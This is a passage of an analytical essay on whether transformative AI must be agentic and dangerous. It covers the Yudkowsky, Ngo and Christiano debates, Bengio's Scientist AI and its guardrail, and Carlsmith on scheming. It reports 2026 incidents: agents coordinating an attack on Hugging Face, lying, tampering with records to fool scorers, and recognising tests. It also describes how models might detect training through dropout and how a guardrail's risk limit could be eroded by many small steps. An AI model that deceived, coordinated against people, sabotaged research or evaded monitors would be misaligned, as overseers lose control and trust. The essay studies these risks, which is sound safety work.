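The difficulty is in connecting the services. When the trial fails, somebody has to decide whether to change the molecule, the dose or the theory of the disease. If people decide, they may become the slowest part of the project. If another service decides, it has to follow the project from beginning to end, and the company has built something much closer to an agent with a goal. The company may also find it cheaper to use one general model for every step, as AI companies mostly do now.

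In the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, hundreds of agents with separate tasks ended up working together. They did not closely resemble Drexler's services, since they were agents under pressure to pass similar tests. But the case shows that short, separate assignments don't guarantee separate aims once systems can communicate. A company could reduce this risk by building its services on different models and restricting the messages they can send one another.

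### Short memories and short training

Another way to prevent an AI from making long-term plans is to limit its memory or train it only on short tasks. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, the 2025 paper that proposed Scientist AI, recommends limiting that system's memory. Each question goes to a fresh copy, which has no memory of earlier questions and always gives the same answer to the same input.

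Limiting the training horizon means limiting how long after an action its results can affect the AI's reward. Developers often apply a discount factor d, so that a reward n steps away counts for dⁿ of its full value. If d is 0.9, a reward 50 steps away counts for about 0.5%, and the AI learns almost nothing from it. If d is 0.999, the same reward counts for about 95%. Developers can also end every training task after an hour, so that the AI is never rewarded for results that come a week later.

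Both limits reduce persistence, and Ngo's imagined scientist that loses track of its work after a few days shows what such an AI might be like. But neither limit guarantees that an AI has no lasting aims. An aim that training has built into a network's weights would be present in every fresh copy, much as a man who loses his memory every night still wakes up with the same temperament. A thousand copies that all prefer the same outcome could push towards it without communicating. Yudkowsky's example of Transformer-XL also suggests that training an AI on one-hour tasks doesn't settle what it would do with a month.

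Users also want persistence, and they can supply it by keeping notes. A 40-hour project divided into one-hour sessions needs 39 handovers. If each handover has a 5% chance of losing something essential, only about 14% of projects will get through all 39 intact (0.95³⁹). Users will therefore want better notes, but as the notes improve, the short memory limits the system less. The limit works best for short tasks, such as checking a proof or estimating the strength of an alloy.

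### Scientist AI

Scientist AI is the most detailed of these proposals. Bengio and his co-authors think that today's AI picks up goals by imitating people and by earning rewards for results. In *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* (September 2026), Bengio wrote that agents in that year's incidents had coordinated "toward goals nobody had specified". His alternative is an AI that only tries to understand the world, as an ideal scientist would.

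The 2025 proposal divides agency into three "pillars", each a matter of degree:

- Affordances are the actions a system can take. A person with locked-in syndrome, who is conscious but paralysed, may be brilliant and still have almost none.
- Goal-directedness is a preference for one outcome over another, beyond what the evidence supports. A program that predicts storms from past weather has no such preference. It acquires one if its makers train it to give storms twice the weight that the records justify.
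- Intelligence is knowledge and the ability to reason with it.

The paper claims that the worst dangers require intelligence, goals and the ability to act, so removing any one of them would prevent most ways of losing control of an AI. Scientist AI keeps intelligence, removes goals and, as a second precaution, limits the system to giving probabilities. This definition of dangerous agency is narrower than Yudkowsky's. His hypothetical outcome pump has no preferences but still kills its operators, because it selects outputs by their effects on the real world. Whether Scientist AI avoids that problem depends on how developers train it.

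### Theories first, answers second

Scientist AI combines a world model, which proposes theories that could explain the data, with an inference machine, which uses those theories to answer questions. It weights each theory by how well it fits the data and how short its description is, with each extra bit of length halving the weight.

Suppose two theories of how a drug works fit the evidence equally well, but one takes 100 bits to state and the other 102. Their weights are 80% and 20%. The shorter theory predicts a 1% chance of liver damage and the longer one predicts 40%. The inference machine reports the weighted average, 0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 40% = 8.8%. An AI that adopted only the shorter theory would report 1%, and doctors using it would have no warning of the higher risk.

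Considering every theory is impossible, so a neural network approximates the answer. The paper compares this to Go, whose rules fit on a page but which takes a very large network to play well. Just as a Go program can improve by playing games it generates from the rules, the inference machine can train on examples that the world model generates. More computing power should therefore make its answers more accurate, even without new data. But this relies on finding good theories, and the paper acknowledges that no practical search can guarantee that.

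In this design, developers also convert "X" in a document into "this author wrote X", and the system has to estimate separately whether X is true. If someone writes online that they would do anything to avoid being switched off, a language model learns to produce sentences like that. Scientist AI is supposed to learn that somebody wrote the sentence and to look for the reason.

### No stake in the answer

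In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) focus on a property they call consequence invariance, which requires that training never favour a version of the system because of the effects its answers have once people use them.

Suppose an AI publishes a forecast of the chance of a bank run. If it publishes 40%, savers are uneasy and the chance really is 40%. If it publishes 99%, they panic and a run is almost certain. Both forecasts are accurate once published. An AI rewarded for turning out to be right will learn to publish 99%, because that forecast will hardly ever be wrong. Under consequence invariance, the AI estimates what would follow from each forecast, but nothing in its training rewards it for causing a panic. A separate program chooses between the two forecasts using written rules that people can inspect, such as preferring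 the less harmful one.

This comes close to what the outcome pump lacks. The system can think about the consequences of its answers, but developers don't select it by those consequences. The rule is demanding because it also restricts how developers run their projects. It forbids them to keep whichever version made better forecasts after release. It allows them to include actual outcomes in the data for a later training run, but only as ordinary records.

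Training could still produce a dangerous system by accident. Bengio and colleagues prove that the probability of this is at most C × R. R is the largest share of dangerous systems among untrained ones with about the same training error, and C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the probability would be at most one in a million. But they say neither number can be computed directly in practice, so the theorem does not show that C × R is small.

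They expect R to be small because serious harm would take many coordinated mistakes. In their example, the system checks a mental-health chatbot's replies for harm. To injure 100 users gradually, it might have to approve a harmful reply 100 times for each of them. If 1% of systems made any given error, and the errors were independent, the share making all 10,000 would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. They present this as an illustration and don't assume independence in the theorem. But the tiny figure depends on independence. A system that wrongly believed flattery to be harmless could make all 10,000 errors because of that one misconception, so the share of dangerous systems might be closer to 1% than to 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

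### Three uses, and what exists so far

The 2025 paper proposes three uses for Scientist AI. It could help researchers form hypotheses and design experiments. It could serve as a guardrail that estimates the harm another AI's proposed action might cause and blocks the action if the risk is too high. It could also help people find out whether safe superintelligent agents are possible, without relying on an agent that might sabotage the work.

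The guardrail is the most developed of the three. The 2026 version compares the odds of a specified harm if an answer is released with the odds if it is not. It withholds the answer if releasing it would raise the natural logarithm of the odds by more than a set limit. An answer that raises the probability of harm from 1% to 2% adds about 0.7, so a guardrail with a limit of 0.1 would block it but allow one that adds 0.05. A hundred answers that each add 0.05 could add 5 if their effects accumulate, which would raise a 1% risk to about 60%. Bengio and colleagues recognise this problem and say that anyone who deploys the system must also show that the total stays acceptable.

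According to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* (November 2026), Bengio launched the nonprofit LawZero in Montreal in June 2025, with $40 million in philanthropic funding, to develop this kind of AI. Its main result so far is the mathematical safety case of July 2026, which specifies what converting text into claims must achieve but does not provide a finished algorithm for it. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) proposes experiments to test the assumptions. One method Bengio and colleagues describe is to search for dangerous systems among many with similar training error. Finding many dangerous ones would refute the claim that R is small, but finding none would not prove it.

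LawZero has also published an experiment in which researchers disturbed a language model's internal activity while it read one of several sentences, then asked the model which sentence it was. Models from the Llama, Olmo and Qwen families easily identified the sentence, often with perfect accuracy. Developers use one of the disturbances, dropout, in training, so a model might be able to detect that it is being trained without any clue in the text. The result strengthens the case for an AI with no reason to exploit such knowledge, but the experiment didn't test Scientist AI.

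### Building an agent around a predictor

Anyone can give a model without goals the properties of an agent by adding a scaffold, which is a program that supplies instructions, tools and memory. The 2025 paper describes how somebody could do this to Scientist AI, deliberately or not:

1. The program asks what an agent pursuing a certain goal would do next.
2. It carries out the answer.
3. It adds the result to the next question and starts again.

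Suppose the goal is to win a building contract. The AI predicts that a ruthless bidder would bribe an official, and a program acting on that prediction sends the bribe. The AI had no goal and its prediction was accurate, but the whole system pursued the contract by criminal means. Yudkowsky raised a similar worry about Ngo's hypothetical planner. Developers first trained language models only to predict text, but people have also built them into systems that act. By one account, somebody connected GPT-3 to a command line within weeks of its release in June 2020 and tried to make it autonomous.

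The paper's answer is to use a second copy of Scientist AI as a guardrail that refuses dangerous requests, along with security measures and laws. The guardrail has to be at least as capable as the AI it checks. Bengio and colleagues say the design separates the part that acts from the part that must stay honest. The goal is in the scaffold, where people can read and change it, rather than in a network's weights. That is an advantage over an agent with hidden goals, and it would make Christiano's test easy to pass, because changing the instruction changes what the system pursues.

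The guardrail doesn't help against someone who steals the model and runs it without the guardrail. *Unfortunately, I think that tool AIs want to become agents* argues that this is hardly an objection to tools in particular, because people could use the methods behind any well-behaved AI to build a badly behaved one. That is a fair point when comparing designs. But the necessity claim is about whether the first transformative system will be dangerous, and a predictor that becomes a dangerous agent when somebody adds a short program is at least close to being a dangerous agent itself.

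The safety case covers only the predictor and leaves the safety of agents built on it to later work. LawZero says that extending the design to agents is part of its current research. Gwern's argument also applies here, because a company that runs an agent on top of a predictor will see which predictions led to successful projects, and training the predictor on those successes would probably improve the agent. Bengio and colleagues warn that such training would bring back the pressure their design is meant to exclude.

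### Choosing what to investigate

Good theories depend on good evidence, and scientists get evidence by deciding what to investigate. If an AI has to make such decisions too, it may need some agency just to understand the world well.

The 2025 paper answers that the AI can calculate which experiment would be most informative and leave people to run it. Suppose two theories are equally likely. If an experiment has a 90% chance of a positive result under the first theory and 10% under the second, it is expected to provide about 0.53 bits of information about which theory is right. If the chances are 60% and 40%, the expected gain is only about 0.03 bits. The calculation uses only probabilities that Scientist AI already provides. Because there are too many possible experiments to list, the paper proposes training a separate generator to suggest informative ones.

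This answer is convincing when somebody has already chosen the question. But an AI that seeks as much information as possible has a preference about what happens, and the design is supposed to remove such preferences. It could even gain by tampering with the source of its information. The paper recognises that risk and proposes excluding such tampering from the experiments the AI may consider, and using the guardrail to reject harmful or unethical experiments.

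The 2026 safety case deals similarly with searches, databases and other tools. A scaffold may use them only to improve the answer to the current question, and if a learned component chooses among them, its measure of success must be better prediction, not some effect on the world. Another choice is which possible explanations to consider, which one component makes while another estimates how likely each explanation is. The system still makes choices, but their purpose is limited to explaining the data.

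Somebody still has to decide which questions matter. Information gain can rank experiments on a disease, but it can't determine whether to study that disease or a rarer one, because that choice depends on what people value. In Scientist AI, people make the choice or write rules for it. An AI that automated most scientific research would face many such choices, and developers would have to write rules for most of them or let the system learn its own.

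## The main disagreements restated sense by sense

Automating most scientific research would rely on some kinds of agency much more than others, and some kinds are harmless on their own. For each of the five senses, the table below shows whether transformative work needs that kind of agency, and whether it makes a system dangerous alone or only when combined with other properties.

| Sense | Does transformative work need it? | Is it dangerous alone or only in company? |
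|---|---|---|
| General search capability | Yes for automating most research. A narrow task, such as finding a fusion reactor design by simulation, needs strong search in one domain only. | Disputed. Yudkowsky thinks a strong enough search is dangerous alone. His critics think it depends on what the outputs can affect and how people score them. |
| Coherent long-term goals | Probably not. Hard tasks need an AI that pursues an assigned goal past obstacles, though long projects may push it towards lasting aims. | Only in company with enough ability to act on them, and only if they conflict with what people want. |
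| Situational awareness | Largely yes for automating AI research, no for designing proteins. | Only in company with a bad motive, which it makes much harder to find. |
| Planning against overseers | The ability probably comes with any work that an AI has to explain to people. No task needs the disposition. | Harmful alone, catastrophic only in company with great ability or access. |
| Autonomous resource acquisition | Founding a company or melting GPUs takes the ability. Research can run on resources that people supply. | Harmful alone, in proportion to the amount. |

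The necessity claim needs a row with a clear "yes" to both questions, and there is none. The conclusion can still be argued for in two ways. One is to say, as Yudkowsky does, that strong search is dangerous on its own. The other is to argue that an AI with general search capability will also have the other four properties.

### Search

If agency means general search, Ngo and Yudkowsky largely agree that hard tasks need it. They disagree about whether general search is dangerous in a system without goals of its own.

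The word "agent" makes this harder to see. In November 2021 another AI safety researcher, Rohin Shah, summarised the debate for his newsletter and sent the draft to both of them for correction. The draft said Yudkowsky believed that optimising for a wrong goal is dangerous even if no "agent" wanted that goal. Yudkowsky replied that he would never put it that way, and that if somebody got stuck on the word "agent", he would ask them to carry on without it. In his view, an AI that does alignment research better than people is dangerous because the work is so powerful, however the AI does it.

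Ngo objected to Shah's description of him as defending "narrow" AI. He meant any system short of the intelligence and agency needed to destroy the world, including a very general AI that only answers questions. He pointed out that humans are general intelligences too. He suggested that Yudkowsky was talking about a level of general intelligence that leads to destruction, while Ngo was talking about what less general or less agentic systems can do.

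Shah thought the danger was a matter of degree. He argued that an AI that only states plans can cause extinction only through a plan so complicated that the people carrying it out don't notice where it leads. Limits like this, he argued, raise the level of intelligence at which AI becomes dangerous, and he thought there was a real chance they raise it past the level needed for a pivotal act. If so, Yudkowsky could be right that search alone eventually becomes dangerous but wrong about the weakest transformative AI.

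### Long-term goals

If agency means coherent long-term goals, Ngo and Yudkowsky disagree about whether the first capable systems will have them. In notes published with the first Ngo and Yudkowsky logs, Soares used an image of Yudkowsky's to explain the argument that they will. Someone who trades five oranges for two apples and then two apples for four oranges has lost an orange for nothing. Soares thought that if people forced a 2021 language model to write a detailed plan for saving the world, the plan would be full of steps that work against each other like this. In a plan that works, the steps reinforce one another, like the photons in a laser.

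Soares compared an AI's plan to a laser aimed at a small, distant target, which has to refocus in fog and find a way around mirrors. In this analogy, shutting the AI down is like scattering the beam, and changing its aim is like putting a mirror in the way. Developers want plans that correct for every kind of interference except these two, and Soares thought that was a very unnatural thing to ask for. Yudkowsky called this a good analogy.

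The analogy explains why a plan resists interruption better than it explains why an AI would have lasting aims. A beam can stay on target throughout a six-month project and point somewhere else when the next project begins. This was also Christiano's main point in his reply to Soares about long tasks.

Ngo thought training could give an AI a different kind of goal, obedience, which he found as plausible a goal for a mind as making paperclips. He expected that rewarding obedience across a large amount of data would make it about as strong as the human survival instinct. People sometimes override that instinct, but he considered that level of strength a good starting point. Yudkowsky doubted that training would produce obedience itself rather than something that had merely gone along with it during training. He also thought a paperclip goal would be much easier to train, because a simple goal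 about outcomes produces whatever complicated behaviour the world requires. A book of regulations would need an unmanageable number of rules to achieve as much.

Ngo agreed about the rulebook but said his question was about high-level goals. An obedient AI can plan as flexibly as one that makes paperclips, so the rulebook comparison doesn't settle whether obedience is hard to instil. Yudkowsky's doubt about what training produces is the stronger objection, and it also applies to training an AI to make paperclips.

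### Whether unscary thinking is enough

When Ngo and Yudkowsky resumed their discussion later in September 2021, Soares suggested that they disagreed mainly about "non-scary cognition". He asked whether such cognition could end the period of acute risk, when somebody might build an AI that destroys the world. Alternatively, he asked whether people should expect a fairly long period of pre-scary AI in which they could learn enough to align the scary kind when it came.

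The first hope requires unscary AI to do enormously consequential work, so it conflicts with the necessity claim, at least where the task is a pivotal act. The second requires only that people spend several years practising on weaker systems that fail in instructive ways, so it could come true even if every transformative AI is dangerous.

Soares paraphrased Yudkowsky as confident that there is no "half-capable" stage between AI that memorises shallow patterns and AI that plans like a laser, or at least that humanity won't pass through it slowly. Yudkowsky replied that such a stage was possible. In a comment two months later, he said that he had understated his confidence, and that he would be very pleasantly surprised if people had systems that could dramatically increase world GDP, and were using them for that, for five years. He wrote that no single principle rules this out, but that several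 undramatic things would have to go differently from what he expected.

Shah expected the shallow patterns to deepen gradually. The agents of 2026 look more like that than like either of Soares's two kinds. They can finish tasks that take a person a week, and hundreds of them worked together to attack a company. But the attackers' apparent aim was to pass a test, and several recent models still abandon an assigned goal when the instructions change. This is fairly good evidence that a half-capable stage exists, but we can infer little from it about how long the stage will last. The stage could be short if task length keeps growing at its current rate.

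### What the task demands

Yudkowsky's standard for a powerful AI is much higher than anything Ngo needs. He would ask the AI to build a nanoscale or biological system to make two strawberries, identical down to their cells but not their molecules, and put them on a plate. He uses this example when he doesn't want to argue about pivotal acts. The hard part is inventing a field of engineering where simulating everything in detail takes too much computation. He expects the first AI able to do this to plan like a laser and end the world, so any safer method would arrive too late. Ngo called the standard pretty reasonable.

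Making the strawberries is still much harder than the least demanding transformative task. Suppose, on an invented scale, that designing much better medicines takes a capability of 30, automating most research takes 60, taking over the world takes 70, and making the strawberries takes 90. An AI could then transform medicine or research before it could take over, but it could take over before it could make the strawberries. So two people could disagree about whether a transformative AI must already be dangerous and both be right, if one had the strawberries in mind and the other had medicine.

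Yudkowsky would reply that medicine doesn't prevent anyone from building a lethal AI. He rejected both of the lesser feats that Ngo proposed as pivotal acts, which were monitoring AI projects and persuading world leaders of the danger. He said that close enough monitoring was politically unrealistic, and that the version governments might accept would stop working once the know-how spread. He added that the AI would do little of the work, so people could ask why they weren't monitoring already. Persuading world leaders, in his view, takes superhuman manipulation, which is about the worst domain in which to try to align an AI.

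Yudkowsky saw one way his view could turn out to be too strict. Ngo had asked how designing a self-assembling nanotech computer differs from predicting how proteins fold. Yudkowsky answered that if the two tasks don't differ in kind, people might safely design the computer with a successor to AlphaFold 2, though he doubted they could.

Yudkowsky also complained, in his discussion with Shah, that optimistic proposals stay too abstract. When asked how powerful a helpful AI would be, someone imagines it writing recipes for protein factories that build nanotechnology, but when asked how safe it would be, they imagine it giving a mathematician a hint. This mistake is like letting "agentic" change its meaning between two premises, but here the task changes. Pessimists can make the same mistake by imagining nanotechnology when they judge the danger and ordinary research when they judge how soon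 the AI will arrive.

### Whether the properties come as a bundle

Two people who agree on a task may still disagree about how often the properties occur together. Suppose the first AI able to do the task certainly has general search capability, and each of the other four properties has a 50% chance of being present. If the four are independent, the chance that the AI has all of them is 0.5⁴, or 6.25%. If they always occur together, the chance is 50%. So two people could agree on the probability of each property and still differ by a factor of eight on the probability of the whole set. Someone who gives equal weight to the two possibilities would put that probability at about 28%.

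The two views also differ on a system that has already shown one of the four. On the bundle view it certainly has the other three, while on the independent view the chance that it has all three is 12.5%. The independent view is less reassuring before any of the four has been observed, because it gives a 94% chance that a system has at least one, compared with 50% on the bundle view.

Yudkowsky argues that these abilities come as a bundle, because the same "deep patterns" that solve hard problems would also serve for self-modelling, scheming and gaining power. Ngo replied that an AI can have just a little of the ability to reason about its effects on the world, depending on its training data. Yudkowsky thought the amount mattered less than the underlying machinery, and said that asking people in the 16th century for one mRNA vaccine would not be very different from asking them for a hundred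 million.

He also thought that human oddities begin to fade at the top of the range. John von Neumann, for example, was one of the greatest mathematicians and helped to generalise the theory of utility functions, but he was also fairly reflective about his own thinking and had opinions about politics. However, von Neumann had the same evolutionary history as everyone else, so we can't tell from him which of his traits a differently trained mind would share.

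Ngo used that history to argue against the bundle. Humans evolved in a harsh environment and in societies that rewarded power-seeking, and each generation had to learn almost everything from scratch. Yudkowsky agreed that this relearning made humans more agentic. Training a network on mathematics reproduces few of these conditions, so Ngo expected it to produce less power-seeking for the same level of understanding.

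Ngo considered GPT-3 some evidence for his view, because it could reason a little without being very agentic. He said he would have been significantly less optimistic if models had needed training in complex simulated environments before they could reason. Yudkowsky thought that GPT-3 lacked agency because it had only memorised shallow patterns, and that making such models larger probably wouldn't be enough for true AGI. Developers have since added a great deal of reinforcement learning, including on long tasks that a model completes by taking actions. Basic reasoning came first, as Ngo hoped, but much of the recent progress has come by the route he said would worry him.

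Yudkowsky's other example was the beaver, which builds dams without any general ability to learn new domains. He wondered whether an AI could build nanotechnology that way. But no animal has evolved to smelt iron and make itself claws, although iron claws would surely have been useful, so some achievements may need general learning. Ngo answered that evolution also has difficulty producing things engineers find trivial, such as spinning wheels, and that people could fill in the gaps for a less general AI. Specialised systems working with human engineers might therefore do things that no specialised animal could.

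Ngo later moved somewhat towards the bundle. In Filan's interview *First Principles of AGI Safety with Richard Ngo* (2022), he described three aspects of general intelligence: coping with many environments, learning from few examples, and acting coherently over long periods. He thought they are connected because all three require an AI to get more out of less, whereas in a narrow domain it can memorise rules of thumb. That links search to steady work on a long project, but it doesn't link either of them to wanting anything after the project ends.

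How confident to be in the bundle also depends on how far to trust a general theory of agency. Ngo thought Yudkowsky had once relied too heavily on the idea of AI improving itself, since AI had become powerful without it. Yudkowsky replied that self-improvement had been a claim about how much further AI could go after a certain point, not about how AI would reach that point. Ngo then asked for successful predictions made in advance from the theory. Yudkowsky acknowledged that there are only two major examples of general optimisers to learn from, natural selection and humans, but said that reasoning carefully about two cases is better than relying on an unstated theory.

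His one prediction was that if developers train a large network until it solves many novel problems, it will tend to give weights to outcomes and probabilities and use them to divide limited resources between plans. The 2025 study by Mazeika and colleagues modestly supports this. It found that larger models' stated choices fit a single ranking better, though consistent choices don't imply long-term aims.

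Recent systems don't behave as a strict bundle would. The strongest models search well across many domains and often recognise tests, and some agents have tampered with records to fool a scorer. Evidence that they keep aims from one task to another is much weaker. Either these properties are separable, or long-term goals arrive later than the rest. Testing only current models can't distinguish these explanations, but repeating the tests on successive models could, if lasting aims turn out to grow in step with capability.

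### Which ability comes first

In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), Carlsmith expects that any AI able to cause a loss of control could also do alignment research as well as the best humans, partly because rogue AIs would probably have to solve the alignment problem for themselves eventually. So he thinks somebody will probably have had an AI capable of this research for at least some time before a loss of control.

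The necessity claim says that an AI able to do transformative work is already dangerous. Carlsmith's claim runs in the opposite direction, saying that a dangerous AI can already do one especially useful kind of work. Both could be true, in which case the two abilities would arrive at about the same time and the useful period would be very short.

His reason also does not fully support the claim. An AI might take control through hacking and persuasion and leave working out how to align its successors until later. It could also fail to align them after taking control, which Carlsmith notes would be no better for humans.

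If he is right about the order, the main problem is getting a capable AI to do the work safely. It might sabotage its research or deliberately do less than it could. Carlsmith has met people who think this is unavoidable, a view he labels "if science then scheming". In one version, which relies on the bundle, serious science requires planners that know their situation and have long-term goals, and any such planner schemes by default. In another, an AI that does science at the level of top humans starts to reflect on what it really wants, finds that this differs from what humans want, and decides to disempower them.

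He doesn't try to refute these arguments in depth, but points out that they imply strong predictions about what science non-scheming AIs will be able to do. He sees several ways to avoid the bundle. Alignment research has a long-term aim, but each AI working on it could have a short assignment. He also doubts that projects such as interpretability need strong situational awareness, though this is less convincing for research that involves building tests for other models.

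Anthropic's models have already solved open problems in physics, and no one has caught them trying to gain power. This is some evidence against the claim that an AI capable of doing science will also scheme. The evidence would be stronger if the models weren't so good at recognising when they are being tested.

Carlsmith agrees with Yudkowsky that alignment research deals with more dangerous subjects, including psychology, game theory and computer security, than most science does. But he thinks the additional risk is worth taking, because models trained on internet text have already been exposed to all three.

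### Christiano's disagreements

In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), Christiano accepts much of the danger premise but rejects the necessity claim. He thinks there is a good chance that powerful AI systems will deliberately and permanently take power from humanity. He also sees very little chance that people would keep control of the future if incredibly powerful unaligned AIs were running on a server farm.

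Christiano differs from Yudkowsky mainly about what happens before AI can overpower people. He expects that AI able to double the pace of AI research will also greatly speed up alignment research. He thinks that before any AI can overpower people with nanotechnology, other AIs will either have killed them in more ordinary ways or radically advanced human research and development. He also thinks strong AIs could not easily hide their abilities until then, because training that rewards impressive results selects against hiding them. He calls the search for a single pivotal act misguided, because AI can reduce the risk through many smaller contributions, such as convincing demonstrations of the danger.

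Christiano expects early transformative AI to learn small tasks with quick feedback and then combine those skills in large projects, at first with many humans involved. Such a project could transform an industry even if no model in it had goals lasting more than a day. In terms of the table, the system would have what the work requires, and long-term goals could stay with the people in charge.

He also rejects natural selection as an analogy for training and prefers animal breeding, because developers can choose what they select for. He thinks that if people had been breeding humans to be friendly and willing to accept correction, they would quite likely have succeeded across the current range of human abilities. With the smartest friendly humans in charge, the breeding might not break down until far beyond that range.

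Dogs don't know that breeders are selecting them, which gives breeders an advantage that AI developers may lose. Christiano agrees that above some level of capability, AIs with many different motives would behave well in training to preserve their influence. So his breeding analogy works best for systems with little situational awareness, or for developers who can check motives without relying on behaviour.

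### Superintelligence and the weakest transformative AI

Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) argues that superintelligence, an AI far better than humans at nearly every mental task, would kill everyone if anybody built it with anything like current methods. The book relies on the bundle because it holds that training an AI to succeed at hard tasks also makes the AI want things its developers never intended.

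A reader could accept all of this and still reject the necessity claim, because the weakest AI able to do a transformative task may be far short of superintelligence. Christiano is close to that position. The necessity claim follows from the book's thesis only if the gap between that AI and superintelligence is very small, or if people will cross the gap before they can use the weaker AI. Christiano objected to this step in 2022, when he wrote that Yudkowsky's case for sharp jumps in capability misapplied an analogy with primate evolution.

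Even if progress is gradual, the gap could be hard to use. A commenter on *Critical review of Christiano's disagreements with Yudkowsky* expected AI to improve gradually and predictably until it can do research on its own, then jump to superintelligence unless somebody interrupts it. The hard part would be stopping at an AI that can do research but isn't much more competent than people. Carlsmith likewise says that time remains extremely valuable even after people have automated alignment research, because doing that research during an intelligence explosion would be very dangerous.
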